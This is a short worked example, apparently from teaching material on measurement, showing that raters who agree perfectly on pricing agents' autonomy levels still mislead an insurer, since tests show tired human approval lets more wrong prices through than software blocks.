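Suppose the insurer wants a quicker method and asks two raters to read the settings files of ten shops. They rate an agent at level 5 if an employee must approve each price and at level 7 if it can publish prices without approval. The files are clear, and the raters agree on all ten shops, so kappa is 1. The insurer charges the level 7 shops more.

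It then tests each shop with 20 wrong prices on a copy of its website:

| Level given by both raters | Shops | How the shop controls prices overnight | Average number of wrong prices published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | A tired employee approves each change by phone | 17 of 20 |
| 7 | 5 | Software blocks large changes | 5 of 20 |

The insurer has been charging the safer shops more because it needed to know how many mistakes would reach customers, and the autonomy ratings didn't measure that. The raters accurately recorded whether a shop's rules required an employee to approve each price. They never disagreed, so more training wouldn't have exposed the problem. The insurer found it only by comparing the ratings with the test results. The same ratings would be valid for a lawyer who wanted to know whether the rules required an employee's approval.
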